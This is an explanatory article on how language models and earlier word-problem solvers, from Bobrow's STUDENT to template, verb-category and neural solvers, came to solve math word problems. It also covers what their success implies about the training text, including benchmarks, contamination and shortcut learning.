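# Can language models trained on internet text solve new mathematical word problems, and what does that show about the text?

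## Word problems, language models and the inference in question

A word problem is a mathematical question told as a short story, so the solver must work out which calculation to do before doing it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, by training on a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. Nobody writes rules for arithmetic into the network, yet language models now solve word problems that appear nowhere in the writing they learned from. That writing may well have contained what they needed, but this conclusion depends on several separate claims, each with its own evidence, and on what it means for a text to "contain" something, which is hard to define.

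### Why the story is harder than the sum

A baker bakes 4 trays of 15 rolls at 220 degrees, sells 37 and gives away 3. How many rolls are left? The arithmetic is easy: 4 × 15 = 60, 37 + 3 = 40, and 60 − 40 = 20. Most of the work comes before the arithmetic. The solver has to pick out the quantities, see that the temperature is irrelevant, realise that "4 trays of 15" calls for multiplication although no word says so, and put the steps in a workable order. A solver who overlooks the rolls given away gets 23, and one who adds them back instead of subtracting them gets 26.

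Education researchers usually define a word problem as a verbal description of a situation, with a question that the reader can answer by applying mathematical operations to numbers in the text (Verschaffel, Depaepe and Van Dooren, *Word Problems in Mathematics Education*, 2020). This definition excludes bare sums such as 4 + 5, as well as real-life questions such as whether there is enough petrol to get home, where nobody has supplied the numbers.

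Davis writes in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that solving a word problem takes knowledge of elementary mathematics, the language of the problem, and the world. People tend to overlook the last because they all have it. For example, if A gives X to B, then B has X and A no longer does. The baker's story depends on this fact but never states it.

Putting a sum into a story can make it much harder for young children. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) gave first graders matched problems as stories and as bare sums. When a story asked how many fewer marbles John has than Mary, 27% of the children answered correctly, while all of them solved the matching sum, 6 − 2. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), who recount these figures in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, add that the story version was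 harder in 14 of the 18 categories of problem and no easier in the other four. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) point out in *Word problems*, a review of the field, that many pupils who calculate well and understand texts well still fail at word problems. They take this as a sign that building a mental model of the situation is a separate skill.

The penalty does not always appear, though. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six and found that within each grade they did no worse on stories than on bare sums, even when the story included an irrelevant number. One test item has nearly the same structure as the baker problem: Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and buys a box with 3 DVDs for 24 euros, and the 3 is not needed for the answer. In Koedinger and Nathan's own experiments, beginning algebra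 students did better on simple stories than on the equivalent equations, because they had trouble reading the equations.

Hickendorff's suggested explanation is that practised pupils recognise the type of problem and put the numbers into a familiar calculation without picturing the situation. Pupils clearly do something like this. Daroczy and colleagues describe a study in which 97 first and second graders heard that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and had to say how old the captain is. Seventy-six worked out an answer from the numbers.

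Machines also take shortcuts. Davis describes a system that had apparently learned, from one collection of problems, to multiply when it met "every" and divide when it met "each". This worked as long as the test problems followed the same pattern. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the solver worked out which calculation was needed. An irrelevant number like 220 is useful because a solver that uses every number in the problem will get the wrong answer.

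### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

Training uses the same predictions. The collection of text a model learns from is its corpus, and at every position in the corpus the true next token is already there, so no person has to label anything. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

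loss at position t = −log p(true next token | all tokens up to t)

Suppose the corpus contains the baker's story followed by "There are 20 left", and the input so far ends at "There are". The model gives "23" a probability of 0.5 and "20" a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on how the model spread the other 0.9. At the next position, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9, so the loss is about 0.11. The average over the two positions is about 1.2. Training then changes all the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, slightly in the direction that lowers this average. If the probability of "20" rises to 0.8, the loss at that position drops to 0.22.

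This procedure doesn't mark "20" as the answer to a problem. It gives "20" the same weight as "left", so a model could predict web text fairly well on average and still be very bad at word problems like the one about the baker. Why, then, would anyone expect learning to predict text to teach a model arithmetic?

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an early argument that a model could learn to answer questions by learning to predict text. Training a model to answer questions uses the same loss as training it to predict text, but scores only some of the positions. A model that predicted all the text as well as possible would therefore also answer as well as possible wherever the text contained questions with answers. They conceded that this was a slightly toy setting and that the real difficulty was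 getting anywhere near the optimum. They guessed that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because doing so improves its predictions.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a recent survey by Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), raises the standard opposing worry that the loss rewards each token locally and does not reward a derivation for being valid as a whole. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Radford and colleagues were describing an optimum that no training run reaches, while the worry is about what training favours on the way there. Only experiments can settle how much arithmetic a model picks up short of the optimum.

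### Stages of training, and written steps

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus made from a cleaned-up scrape of the web, with 156 billion tokens. They note that corpora of this size are likely to contain many question-and-answer pairs that nobody added for training, such as those in lists of frequently asked questions. Pretraining produces the base model.

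Later training covers everything after that. It usually includes fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses. Developers also train models on people's preferences between two responses. The important kind for mathematics is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model makes attempts at a problem and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) remark at the start of *Post-training*, their chapter on these later stages, that there are limits to what one can expect from prediction alone. Hardly anyone today uses a base model without later training, which makes it harder to say where a given ability came from.

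A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the baker problem, it might be "4 × 15 = 60, 37 + 3 = 40, 60 − 40 = 20". Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so when the model reaches the answer, it only has to subtract two numbers that are already in its input.

Writing out a solution before answering can make a model much more accurate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on worked solutions, and it got 20.6% of test problems right. When they fine-tuned it to give the answer directly, it got only 5.2% right. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested models on harder problems and found that the models did worse when they wrote out a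 solution first. Presumably written steps help only a model that gets most of the steps right.

### GSM8K, MATH and contamination

Those two papers also introduced the test sets that much of the later evidence relies on. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers composed the problems and were instructed to avoid reusing templates. Like the baker problem, each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

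MATH, a dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Each has a worked solution and a difficulty grade from 1 to 5. Some are stories, such as one about choosing marbles, but many are not, so a score on MATH reflects mathematical skill more than the ability to understand a described situation.

In 2021 both sets looked difficult. Models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a sample of 20 problems. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the trend and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they rightly called impractical. Davis puts the models of 2023 at between 10⁹ and 10¹² parameters. Even at the end of 2023, Davis wrote that no AI system was reliable on elementary problems that call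 for common sense.

As of late 2026, language models have largely solved the school-level problem sets. The best models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). AI systems have also proved long-open mathematical conjectures.

High scores on a public test set may reflect contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training text. Both test sets are public, so a corpus scraped from the web can easily include them. Many of the problems in MATH were already on a public website for competition mathematics before the dataset existed. Developers commonly delete training documents that share long runs of words with a test. This catches verbatim copies but would probably miss a reworded problem, such as one about a florist who fills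 4 buckets with 15 tulips each, sells 37 and gives away 3.

### The inference

Laid out in steps, the reasoning from a model's success to the contents of its corpus goes like this:

1. The model solves the problems.
2. The problems were new: neither they nor close copies of them were in the corpus.
3. The ability to solve them came from the corpus.
4. Therefore the corpus contained usable information about how to solve them.

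Test scores alone are not enough to show that a model solves the problems, as the "every" and "each" shortcut illustrates. Altered problems, which change the names, numbers, wording or conditions of a known problem, are a better check. A model that really solves the baker's problem should still answer 20 when the oven is at 180 degrees, and should answer 23 when the baker keeps the 3 rolls.

In principle, searching the corpus would show whether the problems were new. In practice, developers have mostly not published detailed accounts of what their corpora contain, so outsiders write fresh problems instead. Zhang and colleagues commissioned 1,205 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and the strongest models did about as well on these as on the originals. Newness matters because the inference is meant to establish procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to carry out a kind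 of calculation. If the florist's problem was in the corpus, it is easier to conclude that the corpus contained something useful, but that conclusion is much less interesting, because the model might have taken one answer from the text rather than a way of finding answers.

The premise that the ability came from the corpus is the one people most often leave unstated, and it can fail in more ways than the others. The GSM8K scores from 2021, for example, came from models that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on the 7,500 training problems and taught to use a calculator for the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues put five worked examples from GSM8K into every prompt. These probably contributed little to the ability, since Jurafsky and Martin report that examples in a prompt mainly convey the task and the format, and can help even when their answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable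 answers complicates the inference much more. The relevant evidence comes from comparing base models with the same models after later training, and from attempts to trace an ability back to particular documents.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on what "contained" means. By one standard measure of information, a corpus of worked solutions encrypted with an unbreakable cipher contains everything the plain solutions do, yet no model could learn anything from it that would help with a problem about bakers. Usable information is how much a reader with limited computing power can learn about one thing from another, so it depends on the reader as well as the text.

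Some of the evidence on this point comes from inside the network. Each layer of a model computes a set of numbers for any input, called the representation of that input. Researchers can train a small second model, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from the representation, such as whether the story calls for subtraction. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the representation of the baker's story. To support a claim about the corpus, researchers must also show that the network learned to represent the property from that text.

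## Hand-designed features, and the first networks that did without them

Computers solved word problems long before language models existed, but people had to supply most of the knowledge that connects a story to its calculation. Early programmers wrote this knowledge as rules. Later researchers used algorithms that learned from examples, but they still chose which properties of the text the algorithms would measure, such as the verb nearest to each number. These chosen properties are called hand-engineered features. Whether solvers could work without them matters for judging what a corpus contains, because a solver didn't have to learn from text whatever its designer built in.

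### STUDENT

Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT read algebra problems in a restricted form of English and printed the answers. In his 1964 MIT doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, Bobrow chose a practical definition of understanding, under which a computer understands a part of English if it accepts sentences from that part and answers questions based on the information in them.

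O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter about the program, gives a typical problem. Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the task is to find "the number of customers Tom gets", which is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements.

STUDENT first replaces set phrases with standard ones, so that "twice" becomes "2 times". It then cuts the text into what Bobrow calls kernel sentences, short sentences that each state one relation. Next, it compares each kernel sentence with a list of patterns. A sentence of the form "A is B" becomes the equation A = B, and phrases such as "2 times" or "the square of" become operations inside the equation. The words left over become the names of variables. "The number of customers Tom gets" is therefore a single unknown, and the program needs no information about customers or Tom.

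The original wording has both "the number of advertisements he runs" and "the number of advertisements". Because the wording differs, the program has to assume that both phrases name the same quantity, and it reports such assumptions to the user. After that, only algebra remains: 20% of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

Sometimes the text yields too few equations. In one of Bobrow's examples, the distance from New York to Los Angeles is 3,000 miles, a jet flies at an average of 600 miles per hour, and the unknown is the flying time. No sentence links the three quantities, but STUDENT has a small store of general facts, including that distance equals speed times time. With that equation, it gets 5 hours. If the stored facts don't help, the program prints a request for more information.

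The baker problem would probably end in such a request. None of its sentences states that one quantity equals another. Even if a pattern turned "a baker bakes 4 trays" into "the number of trays the baker bakes is 4", the unknown in the question, the number of rolls left, would not appear in any other equation. The phrase "of 15 rolls at 220 degrees" might well become part of a variable's name. A programmer could add the fact that the number left equals the starting number minus the number removed, but the program would also need facts that classify selling, giving away, eating, dropping and burning as ways of removing rolls.

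Someone could also rewrite the story as "The number of rolls baked is 4 times 15. The number of rolls left is the number of rolls baked minus 37 minus 3." STUDENT could presumably solve that, but the person would already have done the hard part, which is working out which operations the story calls for.

### Three solvers that learned from examples

Rules of this kind remained the usual approach until 2014, when several groups began to train solvers on problems paired with their equations or answers. Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, built on the observation that many problems share the same equations apart from the numbers. In one of their examples, an amusement park charges $1.50 for children and $4 for adults, and one day 278 people enter and pay $792 in total. The equations are x + y = 278 and 1.5x + 4y = 792, so 128 children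 and 150 adults came. Replacing the four numbers and the two unknowns with empty slots gives a template that fits any problem of this type.

To solve a new problem, the program chooses a template from those in its training examples and fills the slots with numbers and nouns from the text. Each way of doing this is a derivation, and a log-linear model gives every derivation a probability:

p(y | x; θ) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(x, y′)), with the sum running over all derivations y′

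Here x is the problem and y is a derivation. The function φ(x, y) returns a list of feature values, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives the derivation's total, θ · φ(x, y). If a problem had only two possible derivations, with totals of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. Problems in the dataset have about 4 million derivations on average, so the program keeps only the 200 most promising partial derivations at each step of its search. It then adds up the probabilities of the derivations it found for each answer and returns the most likely answer.

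People wrote the features φ by hand, and training sets their weights θ. Some features link words in the problem to templates. For example, "chemist" suggests a problem about mixing solutions. Others record whether a noun appears in the question, whether two numbers are in the same sentence, whether a preposition connects two words, and whether one number is larger than another. One feature marks the numbers 1 and 2, because phrases like "2 kinds of tickets" rarely contribute to the equations. Two more check whether the solution is positive and whether it is a whole number.

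Kushman and colleagues collected 514 problems from a tutoring website, and their program answered 68.7% of them correctly when they repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the set and tested it on the rest. They had reduced the set's variety by removing every problem whose template occurred fewer than six times, which left 28 templates. Accuracy was 86.1% on templates with more than 20 problems and about 50% on the others. The program could produce the right equation for the baker problem only if it had seen a template equivalent to u = n₁ × n₂ − n₃ − n₄ during training.

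*Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2014) avoided templates by using a program, ARIS, that keeps a running record of who has how many of what. ARIS updates the record after each sentence according to which of seven categories the verb belongs to. Observation verbs state a quantity. Positive and negative verbs raise or lower one owner's count, and two kinds of transfer verb, one for each direction, move things between two owners. Construct and destroy verbs raise or lower both parties' counts.

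In the ARIS paper's example, Liz has 9 black kittens and gives some to Joan. Joan now has 11, and Liz has 5 left, of which 3 have spots. The question is how many Joan got. ARIS classifies "gave" as a transfer from Liz to Joan, so Liz's count becomes 9 − x. It leaves the spotted kittens out of the equation and sets 9 − x equal to the 5 given in a later sentence, so x is 4.

A learning algorithm assigns verbs to categories, using features that Hosseini and colleagues chose. These include the grammatical relations between the verb and the rest of the sentence, and the verb's similarity to 21 sample verbs according to WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. The features don't include the verb itself, so ARIS can classify verbs that were not in its training problems. It solved 77.7% of 395 addition and subtraction problems, and 76.5% when no verb appeared in both the training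 and the test problems.

Kushman's program scored 64.0% on the same 395 problems when the training and test problems came from different sources. When Hosseini and colleagues mixed the sources, Kushman's program did slightly better than ARIS, at 81.8% against 79.5%. Verb categories thus seem to carry over from one set of problems to another, whereas templates work best when the test problems resemble the training problems. But ARIS only adds and subtracts, so it couldn't solve the baker problem, though it might if the problem simply said that the baker made 60 rolls.

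Even when Hosseini and colleagues supplied the right category for every sentence by hand, ARIS got 63 problems wrong. In some of these, the program lacked a fact that most readers would find too obvious to mention, for example, that shorts are not toys, or that a team that plays 12 games and wins 4 has lost the rest.

### The features of the baker's rolls

Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, covered all four operations without templates. They described each calculation as an expression tree, a branching diagram with numbers at the tips and an operation at every fork. The tree for the baker problem has a subtraction at the top fork, with 4 times 15 on one branch and 37 plus 3 on the other.

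The branches leading up from any two numbers in the tree first meet at a particular operation. Here, 4 and 15 meet at a multiplication, 37 and 3 at an addition, and 15 and 37 at the subtraction. A program can reconstruct the whole calculation from the relevant numbers and the operation that joins each pair. Roy and Roth could therefore replace one very hard prediction with a set of simpler ones.

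However, the same calculation can have several trees. One could also subtract 37 from 60 and then subtract 3, and 37 and 3 would then meet at a subtraction. Roy and Roth ruled this out by allowing only what they call monotonic trees, in which no subtraction connects directly to another subtraction, and any addition connected to a subtraction is below it. Similar conditions apply to multiplication and division. They proved that every expression that uses each number at most once has a monotonic tree, and that all its monotonic trees give the same operation for every pair.

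One classifier scores how likely each number is to be irrelevant, and another scores the possible operations for each pair. The program then looks for the expression E with the highest total:

Score(E) = w × (sum of the irrelevance scores of the numbers E leaves out) + (sum of the operation scores of all pairs of numbers E uses)

The weight w balances the two parts. The program also rejects negative answers, and it rejects fractions when the question begins with "how many".

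Both classifiers depend on features that Roy and Roth designed. For the baker problem, a careful person filling in the main ones by hand would produce something like this:

| Number | Verb | Unit | Is it a rate? | Is its unit in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bakes | trays, rolls | no | yes |
| 15 | bakes | rolls | yes, rolls per tray | yes |
| 220 | bakes | degrees | no | no |
| 37 | sells | rolls | no | yes |
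| 3 | gives | rolls | no | yes |

Other features describe pairs of numbers. For 4 and 15, one feature would record that the unit "trays" matches one side of the rate "rolls per tray", which suggests multiplication. For 37 and 3, features would record that the verbs differ, the units are the same and the first number is larger.

With this table, the problem is nearly solved, because 220 is the only number whose unit has nothing to do with the question. But the program has to fill in the table itself by following rules, and it could make two mistakes with this story. The text has no noun after "37", and in such cases the program uses the unit of a neighbouring number. The number just before 37 is 220, so the program might well give 37 the unit "degrees", which would make it look as irrelevant as the oven temperature. The program could also miss the rate. Roy and Roth's examples of rates contain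 words like "per" and "each", which "trays of 15 rolls" does not, and they report that their program missed the rate in "4-dollar toys". On one of their datasets, mistakes in extracting these properties caused 39% of the errors in predicting operations and 57% of the errors in judging relevance.

Roy and Roth tested the full program on three datasets. It solved 72.0% of the 395 problems from Hosseini and colleagues and 73.9% of 562 one-operation problems. The third set had 600 two-operation problems, and every test problem combined operations in a way that no training problem did. The program solved 45.2% of these. Kushman's template solver solved 2.3%, as one would expect of a method that can only reuse equations it has seen.

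### The case for choosing features by hand

Reasonable people concluded from work like this that solvers needed hand-engineered features. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) explains why data alone can't be enough. Suppose each example has 100 yes-or-no properties and a learner must predict a yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible examples, so a million labelled ones leave almost all of them unlabelled. Without some further assumption, the learner can do no better than chance on the rest.

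Features are an obvious place to put such assumptions. Domingos argues that learning is easy when many independent features each correlate with the right answer, and hard when the answer depends on the features in a very complicated way. He calls the features used "easily the most important factor" in why some machine learning projects succeed and others fail.

Word problems seemed to need hand-designed features because the datasets had only a few hundred problems each. Kushman's 514 problems contain 2,352 different words, and each word occurs about eight times on average. A model that starts from the words alone may have no training examples of "gives away". A feature that records whether the verb lowers someone's count lets the model apply to it what it learned from "sells", "loses" and "eats".

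The gap between a problem's wording and its equation added to the difficulty. Changing one verb so that Liz receives kittens from Joan instead of giving them reverses the transfer, but nearly all the other words stay the same. Some equations also depend on unstated facts. In the amusement park problem, x + y = 278 is correct only if every visitor is either a child or an adult, which the problem never states. Roy and Roth believed that "directly predicting this complex expression from text is not feasible".

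They also had experimental support. Without the features that describe individual numbers, their classifier labelled every pair correctly in none of the 600 two-operation problems, down from 25.8%. Kushman and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 68.7% to 42.8% without the features that describe pairs of slots. But these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifiers had no other access to the story, so deleting a feature also deleted the information in it. A learner that could read the whole text might have recovered that information another way.

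Domingos's argument also shows that a learner has to start with some assumptions, but these can be more general than the slogan about features suggests. According to Domingos, assumptions as general as that similar examples have similar answers are often enough to do very well. Whether they would be enough for word problems depended largely on how much data there was.

### Dolphin18K

Feature-based solvers did poorly on the first large test. In *How Well Do Computers Solve Math Word Problems?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) built the Dolphin18K dataset from questions posted on Yahoo! Answers. It has 18,460 problems and 5,871 templates, compared with 514 problems and 28 templates in Kushman's set.

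They compared Kushman's solver and an improved version of it with a crude method of their own that does no grammatical analysis. The crude method finds the training problem that shares the most words with the new one, giving rare words more weight, and copies its template. To decide which number goes in which slot, it copies the arrangement from the most similarly worded training problem with that template.

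| Test set | Kushman's solver | Improved version | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kushman's 514 problems | 68.7% | 79.7% | 71.2% |
| 2,675 hand-annotated linear problems from Dolphin18K | 10.7% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| All 10,644 linear problems from Dolphin18K's evaluation set | did not finish in three days | 17.9% | 18.4% |

In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, no method scored 25% on the whole of Dolphin18K or on any of nine subsets. The comparison with word overlap is stronger evidence against the carefully chosen features than the low scores are, because it suggests that they added nothing on varied problems. Even on the original 514 problems, copying from the most similar problem worked slightly better than Kushman's solver.

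To find out why the scores had dropped so much, Huang and colleagues tested Kushman's solver on the 2,021 problems in Dolphin18K that fit one of Kushman's 28 templates. It got 29.9% right. When they also removed problems until each template was about as common as in Kushman's set, the solver got 50.0%, this time beating word overlap, which got 43.0%. Much of the earlier success had therefore come from having few templates and from a handful of them covering about half the problems.

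Increasing the training set from 500 problems to 9,000 raised the improved solver's accuracy on a fixed test set only from 5.5% to 13.1%. The simple word-overlap method gained more, rising from 6.5% to 18.4%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the field needed new methods.

They did not test ARIS or Roy and Roth's program, neither of which can handle most of the problem types in Dolphin18K. That limitation is evidence that both programs are narrow, but the test results count directly against only one family of features. None of this showed that hand-designed features were unnecessary. Supporters could reply that the right ones had yet to be found.

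### From words to equations

A year later, a neural network did what Roy and Roth had thought infeasible. In *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*, Wang, Liu and Shi (2017) treated the task as translating a story into an equation. The first part of their network updates a set of internal numbers after reading each word of the story. The second part starts from those numbers and writes the equation one symbol at a time. They trained the network on stories paired with their equations, without specifying which properties of the story it should measure.

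Before the network reads a problem, a program replaces the numbers with placeholders, n₁, n₂ and so on. In one example, Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, and Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than Dan. For Jessica's total of 10, the network should output x = n₁ + n₃ + n₂ − n₄. For the baker problem, it should output x = n₁ × n₂ − n₃ − n₄, provided that the oven temperature does not get a placeholder.

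Networks of this kind need a lot of data, so Wang and colleagues also built Math23K, a set of 23,161 Chinese primary-school problems with one unknown each. The network solved 58.1% of them, compared with 47.2% for a word-overlap method and 42.1% for the improved version of Kushman's solver. Using word overlap when that method found a very similar training problem, and the network otherwise, raised the score to 64.7%.

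The network's advantage was larger on unfamiliar equations. Wang and colleagues divided the data again so that none of the 315 templates in the test set appeared in training. The network still solved 47.5% of the problems, while the improved template solver dropped to 15.1%. The template solver could still solve some because more than one template can give the right answer to a problem. A solver that writes its own equations can produce ones it has never seen, which makes it a far better candidate for solving genuinely new problems.

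People still designed parts of the system. Five hand-written rules stopped the network from producing impossible equations, such as ones with two operation signs in a row. People also chose to add a separate small network that used the words around each number to filter out irrelevant numbers, which raised accuracy from 53.7% to 58.1%. But the rules covered only how to write an equation, the filter learned from examples which numbers to drop, and no one wrote features for verbs, units or rates.

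The defenders of hand-engineered features were right about small datasets. On Kushman's 514 problems, the network scored 16.1%, while the improved template solver scored 79.7%. The features made up for scarce data, but their defenders were wrong to think that nothing else could replace them.

### Which way is north?

The first networks still made many errors, and some researchers thought that further work of the same kind would not remove them. *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems* (Robaidek, Koncel-Kedziorski and Hajishirzi, 2018) compared several solvers that learn directly from problems and equations. The best was usually a network that reads the story and picks a template from the training set. It scored 53.0% and 62.8% on two datasets and 57.9% on Math23K. Picking the best available template every time would have scored between 79% and 87%, so missing templates explained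 only part of the shortfall.

Robaidek and colleagues attributed 36% of the errors they examined to what they call semantic limitations. In one such problem, Kendra makes punch from grape juice, cranberry juice and club soda, and the solver has to treat all three as parts of the punch. The researchers thought a powerful enough method might learn this from the problems themselves.

Robaidek and colleagues were more pessimistic about another 19% of the errors, which they put down to missing knowledge of the world. In one example, Mary walks south from school at 3 miles per hour while Sharon walks north at 5, and the problem asks when they will be 20 miles apart. To get the answer, 2.5 hours, a solver has to add the speeds because north and south are opposite directions. The researchers considered such knowledge "impossible to extract from the math data alone" and concluded that solvers would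 need semantic and world knowledge to reach their full potential.

"Impossible" is probably too strong, since a dataset with enough problems about people walking north and south would at least teach a solver to add the speeds when both words appear. The claim is more convincing as a practical judgement, because there are a great many such facts and no set of word problems will cover them all. It also applies only to collections of word problems and doesn't rule out learning such facts from other text.

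Robaidek and colleagues tried giving their solver word vectors, lists of numbers that describe each word, which other researchers had computed from large text collections. On one dataset this cut accuracy from 62.8% to 31.6%. A more sophisticated variant reduced it only to 57.2%, and they suspected that this variant needed more training examples. In 2018, then, there was little evidence that general text could supply the missing knowledge.

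### Answers without questions

Accuracy on the standard datasets still kept rising. By 2021, the best solver examined in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) got 88.7% on a dataset called MAWPS and 82.2% on another called ASDiv-A. The test problems were new to the solvers in the sense that none appeared among the training problems. Patel and colleagues wanted to know how the solvers were getting them right.

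Three neural solvers were trained on complete problems, then tested on problems with the question deleted. In one such problem, Jack starts with 8 pens and Mary with 5, and Jack then gives Mary 3. The missing question could be about Jack's pens, Mary's pens or the total, so a solver that works out what the problem asks for should often fail. But the best solver gave the expected answer to 77.7% of the MAWPS problems and 64.4% of those in ASDiv-A. Always using the most common equation template would have scored only 17.7% and 21.2%.

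In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues built a network with no access to word order. It scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. They examined which words influenced its answers and found that it usually relied on a single one. Given a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied. They then changed the problem so that John delivers 24 letters in all and the question asks for the number of houses. The network multiplied again and got 72 instead of 8. In much the same way, "each" led it to divide. These are the two shortcuts that Davis describes.

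The results with deleted questions don't prove that the solvers ignore questions, because a person could guess the question in many of these stories. If a baker makes 60 rolls, sells 37 and gives away 3, the question will nearly always be how many are left. With the question included, the best solver also got 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems that it had failed without it, so it clearly made some use of the question. Patel and colleagues also note that other networks need not depend on single words as theirs did. The experiments do establish that a solver could score well on these datasets without working out who ends up with what.

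To make this harder, Patel and colleagues wrote a new test set, SVAMP, by altering 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Some alterations change the question, so that it asks about Mary's pens instead of Jack's. Others change the events, so that Mary gives the pens to Jack, or rearrange the sentences without affecting the answer. The altered problems are no harder for a person and still require only math taught in the first four years of school. The best solver got 43.8% of them right.

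Networks that learn their own features can learn bad ones, such as treating the word "every" as a signal to multiply. That feature survived training because it worked on most of the training problems. A human designer would have known not to rely on it, but the designers of the earlier programs could not write down enough good features to cover the range of problems that people actually ask about.

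### Who chooses the features, and what the solver needs

The argument for hand-engineered features claimed both that a person has to choose what the solver measures and that the solver needs the information in those measurements, such as that selling lowers the baker's count or that 15 is a number of rolls per tray. Removing a feature from Roy and Roth's program tested both claims at once, so the result could not show which one it supported.

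Only the first claim turned out to be false. Wang and colleagues' network used no hand-designed features, and it scored 16 percentage points higher on Math23K than a solver that used them.

The second claim still holds. If the baker sells 37 rolls and then gets 3 back, instead of giving 3 away, the right answer changes from 20 to 26. A solver that handles the two stories identically will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. A solver that gets both right must represent "gives away" and "gets back" differently, whether through a category that Hosseini defined or through an unnamed pattern of numbers, which researchers can look for with probes. The solvers in Patel's results could manage without this kind of information only while the test problems followed familiar patterns.

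If people don't supply the information, it has to come from somewhere else. A few thousand word problems had not been enough, at least for the networks of the time. In 2014, Kushman and colleagues found that more background knowledge might have prevented about a quarter of the errors they examined, and they suggested that a solver could get some of that knowledge from the statistics of a large text corpus.

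## How models trained on web text came to solve word problems

By 2020, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on a very large text corpus, and it could do some arithmetic that nobody had set out to teach it. Two years later, similar models were solving most of GSM8K. Later models have beaten all the scores from those years, but the early results are still useful because several of them come from base models. A base model's abilities must come from its corpus, its prompt or the design of its network.

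### GPT-3 and three-digit sums

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with few-shot prompts, which contain some solved examples followed by a new problem. The model continues the text without any change to its parameters.

GPT-3 attempted 2,000 randomly generated problems of each kind. It got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. Model size mattered a great deal, since a smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions.

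A model trained on web text might have memorised the answers to sums in its training text. To check, Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit problems, both with a plus or minus sign and with the operation in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often looked like failures to carry a 1, an error that would be unlikely if it were recalling memorised answers.

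The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as a column of figures in accounts. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and the web is very unlikely to contain the sums of most of them in any layout. The perfect score on two-digit additions is weaker evidence, because there are only 8,100 such pairs and a large corpus could well include the sums of nearly all of them.

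The sums in the baker's story are no harder than these. Yet when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt with problems from MATH, it solved 5.2%. It also got only 21.3% of short calculations like 9 × (7 + 5) right. This was partly because it was weak at multiplication, solving only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. Having to do two operations before writing anything down probably added to the difficulty.

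### A second model to check the first

The first strong results on GSM8K needed much more human help. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the 7,500 training problems and their worked solutions. A model that writes a solution token by token cannot go back and correct a mistake, so one early error usually ruins the rest. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained another model, called a verifier, to judge finished solutions.

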